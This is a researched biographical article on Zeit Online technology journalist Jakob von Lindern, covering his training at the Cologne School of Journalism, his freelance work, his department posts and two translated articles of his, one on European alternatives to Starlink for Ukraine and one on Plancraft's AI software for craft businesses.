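# Jakob von Lindern: career as a technology journalist at Zeit Online

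## Training, teaching and freelance work before 2021

Jakob von Lindern is a German journalist who covers technology for Zeit Online, the online newsroom of the weekly newspaper Die Zeit. He joined in March 2021 and became deputy head of one of its subject departments (*Ressorts*) in late 2023. Before joining, he helped run a journalism school in Cologne and worked as a freelance author.

Everything known about his life before 2021 comes from *Jakob Von Lindern*, a biography of a few sentences on Worldcrunch, a site that publishes Zeit articles in English. The biography is undated and unsigned, but the latest event it mentions is from November 2023.

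Von Lindern was born Jakob Struller in 1989 in Bayreuth, in northern Bavaria. About 16 years later, he made his first attempts at journalism at the Nordbayerischer Kurier, a regional newspaper. He then studied economics and political science in Cologne and Istanbul while training at the Cologne School of Journalism, which specialises in politics and economics. Worldcrunch does not give the dates of his studies or name the universities or the degree.

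The school's trainees usually study for a degree alongside their training. Sagvosdkin (2021) described the course as it stood in 2019 and 2020 in *Qualifiziert für die Zukunft?*, a study of how German business journalists learn economics. The full programme lasts four years and is open to people with no journalistic experience. From the third semester, trainees also take a degree at the University of Cologne. The school's head of training told Sagvosdkin that most choose either social sciences or economics with a social science emphasis. Von Lindern's mix of subjects would fit that pattern.

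Trainees learn most of their economics at the university, while the school concentrates on applying it. They work on articles about business and the economy in weekly teaching newsrooms, take part in joint projects with outside newsrooms, and meet about a dozen companies in sessions of two to eight hours. In 2019 the school also offered 66 hours of its own seminars on business subjects, including 14 hours on consumer journalism, 12 on reading balance sheets and 4 on researching companies. Someone of von Lindern's age would normally have started about ten years earlier, so the details may have differed then.

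He later spent five years in the school's management, responsible for digital training. This probably means he oversaw how trainees learned to work in digital media, but Worldcrunch doesn't describe the teaching or date the post. If he had left the post by the time he joined Zeit Online, he must have started by March 2016, when he was 26 or 27. The 2019 seminars may therefore date from his time in the management, but Sagvosdkin listed only the courses on business and economics, so the list doesn't show what the digital training involved.

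Von Lindern freelanced for publications including the business newspaper Handelsblatt; Die Zeit, whose online newsroom later employed him; and t3n, a website and quarterly print magazine about the digital economy and society. He often worked with colleagues from the journalism office JP4, and wrote mainly about how the internet is changing the world. Worldcrunch's biography of him doesn't list any articles from this period. It also doesn't make clear how much he wrote for each publication, or whether he freelanced during or after his post at the school.

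Other graduates of the school had worked for some of the same publishers. Sagvosdkin examined the careers of 321 graduates named on the school's website and found that Handelsblatt was one of their main employers in journalism. The graduates also included the editor-in-chief of Zeit Online.

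## Posts, reporting and appearances since March 2021

Von Lindern took charge of a department less than two years after joining Zeit Online. Worldcrunch lists him as acting head from January to November 2023 and as deputy head since then. It doesn't explain why the department needed an acting head or what he does as deputy. He has also kept reporting. The two articles of his that Worldcrunch has translated into English are both from 2025.

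The department is probably Digital. Both translated articles are about technology, and Meike Laaff, who wrote one of them with him, co-hosts *Neustart*, Die Zeit's podcast about the digital world. Lisa Hegemann leads the Digital department, according to the undated description of *Geht da noch was?*, a Die Zeit podcast she co-hosts. If von Lindern works there, he is presumably her deputy.

It is uncertain whether he still holds the post in late 2026. Worldcrunch's site listed him as deputy head in 2026, but it may not have updated the biography since 2023.

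### Europe's search for an alternative to Starlink

In March 2025, Laaff and von Lindern examined whether Europe could keep Ukraine online if the country lost Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Worldcrunch published the English version, *Signal To Ukraine?*, on 10 March. The German original probably came out only days before, because the article refers to an announcement by a Starlink competitor "earlier this week".

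Ukraine had an estimated 40,000 mobile Starlink terminals at the time. Soldiers used them to communicate, track targets and coordinate drones, often in places where the war had destroyed landlines and cell towers. Musk had already refused to let Ukraine use the service to coordinate an attack on Russia's Black Sea Fleet. More recently, during talks over a raw materials deal, US officials had reportedly threatened to cut off Ukraine's access, which Musk denied.

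Laaff and von Lindern concluded that Europe could replace Starlink only to an extent. The main candidate was Eutelsat, a British-French company that had acquired the satellite network OneWeb in 2023. Like Starlink, OneWeb uses satellites in low orbit, but it had just over 600, while Starlink had more than 7,000. Eutelsat said it could match Starlink's service across Europe by combining these satellites, which orbit at 1,200 kilometres, with others at about 35,000 kilometres. Its chief executive, Eva Berneke, told Bloomberg that Ukraine already had "thousands" of its terminals and that 40,000 more could follow within months.

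Andreas Knopp, a professor of satellite communications at the Bundeswehr University in Munich, was more guarded and saw "no real alternative" to Starlink in Ukraine at that point. He said OneWeb's low-orbit satellites alone would provide much less bandwidth. Adding those in higher orbits could bring performance close to Starlink's, but users would have to know which satellite to use for which purpose.

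The higher satellites have another drawback, which the article mentions only in connection with Govsatcom, an EU programme that pools member states' satellite capacity. Govsatcom relies mainly on geostationary satellites, which circle in step with the Earth's rotation. Knopp considered these less suitable for military tasks that need an instant connection, such as tracking moving targets. Eutelsat's higher satellites are also geostationary, so they would add bandwidth without helping much with some of the work for which Ukrainian soldiers used Starlink.

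Berneke's numbers soon looked optimistic. In early April 2025, Ukraine had fewer than 1,000 terminals connecting to Eutelsat's network, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Germany finances Ukraine's use of Starlink alternative Eutelsat, Reuters reports*. Berneke was now aiming for between 5,000 and 10,000 "relatively fast". The earlier count may have included unconnected terminals already in the country. Laaff and von Lindern had attributed both original figures to Berneke without vouching for them. The Kyiv Independent also reported that the German government had been funding the service for about a year. The English version of Laaff and von Lindern's article doesn't mention this, although it would clearly have interested German readers.

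The EU's own network, IRIS², was too far off to help. Laaff and von Lindern reported that the full network wasn't expected to operate until 2030. The EU launched the project in 2022 with a planned investment of more than €10 billion, most of it public money, but didn't sign the contract with an industrial consortium until December 2024. Eutelsat is contributing €2 billion. Andrea Rotter, head of foreign and security policy at the Hanns Seidel Foundation, a German political foundation, welcomed the growth of a European competitor but called Europe's efforts "too little, too late".

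Knopp advised investing in OneWeb immediately and giving Eutelsat state funding. The British government had already rescued OneWeb with public money after it filed for bankruptcy in 2020. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, OneWeb could no longer launch satellites from Russian territory and had to depend on SpaceX. Laaff and von Lindern reported Knopp's call for subsidies but did not endorse it.

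### AI in the skilled trades

Von Lindern's other translated article, *German Craft Meets AI*, is about Plancraft, a Hamburg company that sells subscription software to small craft businesses. Worldcrunch published the article on 13 November 2025 under his name alone. Julian Wiedenhaus, Alexander Noll and Richard Keil founded Plancraft in 2020. By the time of the article, it had more than 100 employees and had just raised €35 million from investors.

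The software produces quotes, records working hours and sends messages to employees. Von Lindern focuses on a function for taking measurements at a customer's home. A tiler measuring a bathroom has to note how many square metres of tiles the job needs and whether there are recesses, corners or edges. These notes are the basis for the quote and for planning the work. With Plancraft, the tiler can dictate them into an app, and a speech model separates the numbers from the descriptions and from instructions for colleagues. Another AI tool answers the phone, logs customers' requests and drafts quotes.

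Wiedenhaus told von Lindern that the hard part was adapting the product to each trade. A carpenter needs different things from an electrician, and many tradespeople use little or no software and are reluctant to start. Plancraft's staff therefore spend a lot of time standing next to customers as they use the product. Von Lindern concludes that this part of the work still needs people, just as laying tiles does.

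Wiedenhaus is the only person quoted in the English version. It includes no customers or competitors, and no figures on how much time the software saves. It explains Plancraft's aims well, but is weak evidence that the product works.

Von Lindern also comments on AI himself in the article. He writes that it will reduce the number of office jobs in many sectors, and that people expect it to transform manual work sooner or later. He is sceptical of how the heads of large technology companies talk about AI, writing that they make it sound as if it only has to become more powerful to "somehow, almost magically" solve every problem. He contrasts this with Wiedenhaus's task of making something that tradespeople want to use. He also admits that, before the interview, he didn't know what a "measurement" was in the building trades.

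These are passing comments in a translated news feature, so they give only a rough idea of his opinions. Neither of the two translated articles deals with AI safety or regulation.

### Moderating

Von Lindern also moderates discussions for Zeit Online about technology and its effects on society. WeAreDevelopers, which organises conferences for software developers, lists him as a moderator on how people and AI work together. Its profile of him doesn't give a session title or date, or name any speakers. WeAreDevelopers describes his work as examining how people and AI can form "effective, lasting partnerships" in the workplace, which sounds more enthusiastic than his article on Plancraft.

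No award for his journalism was found.
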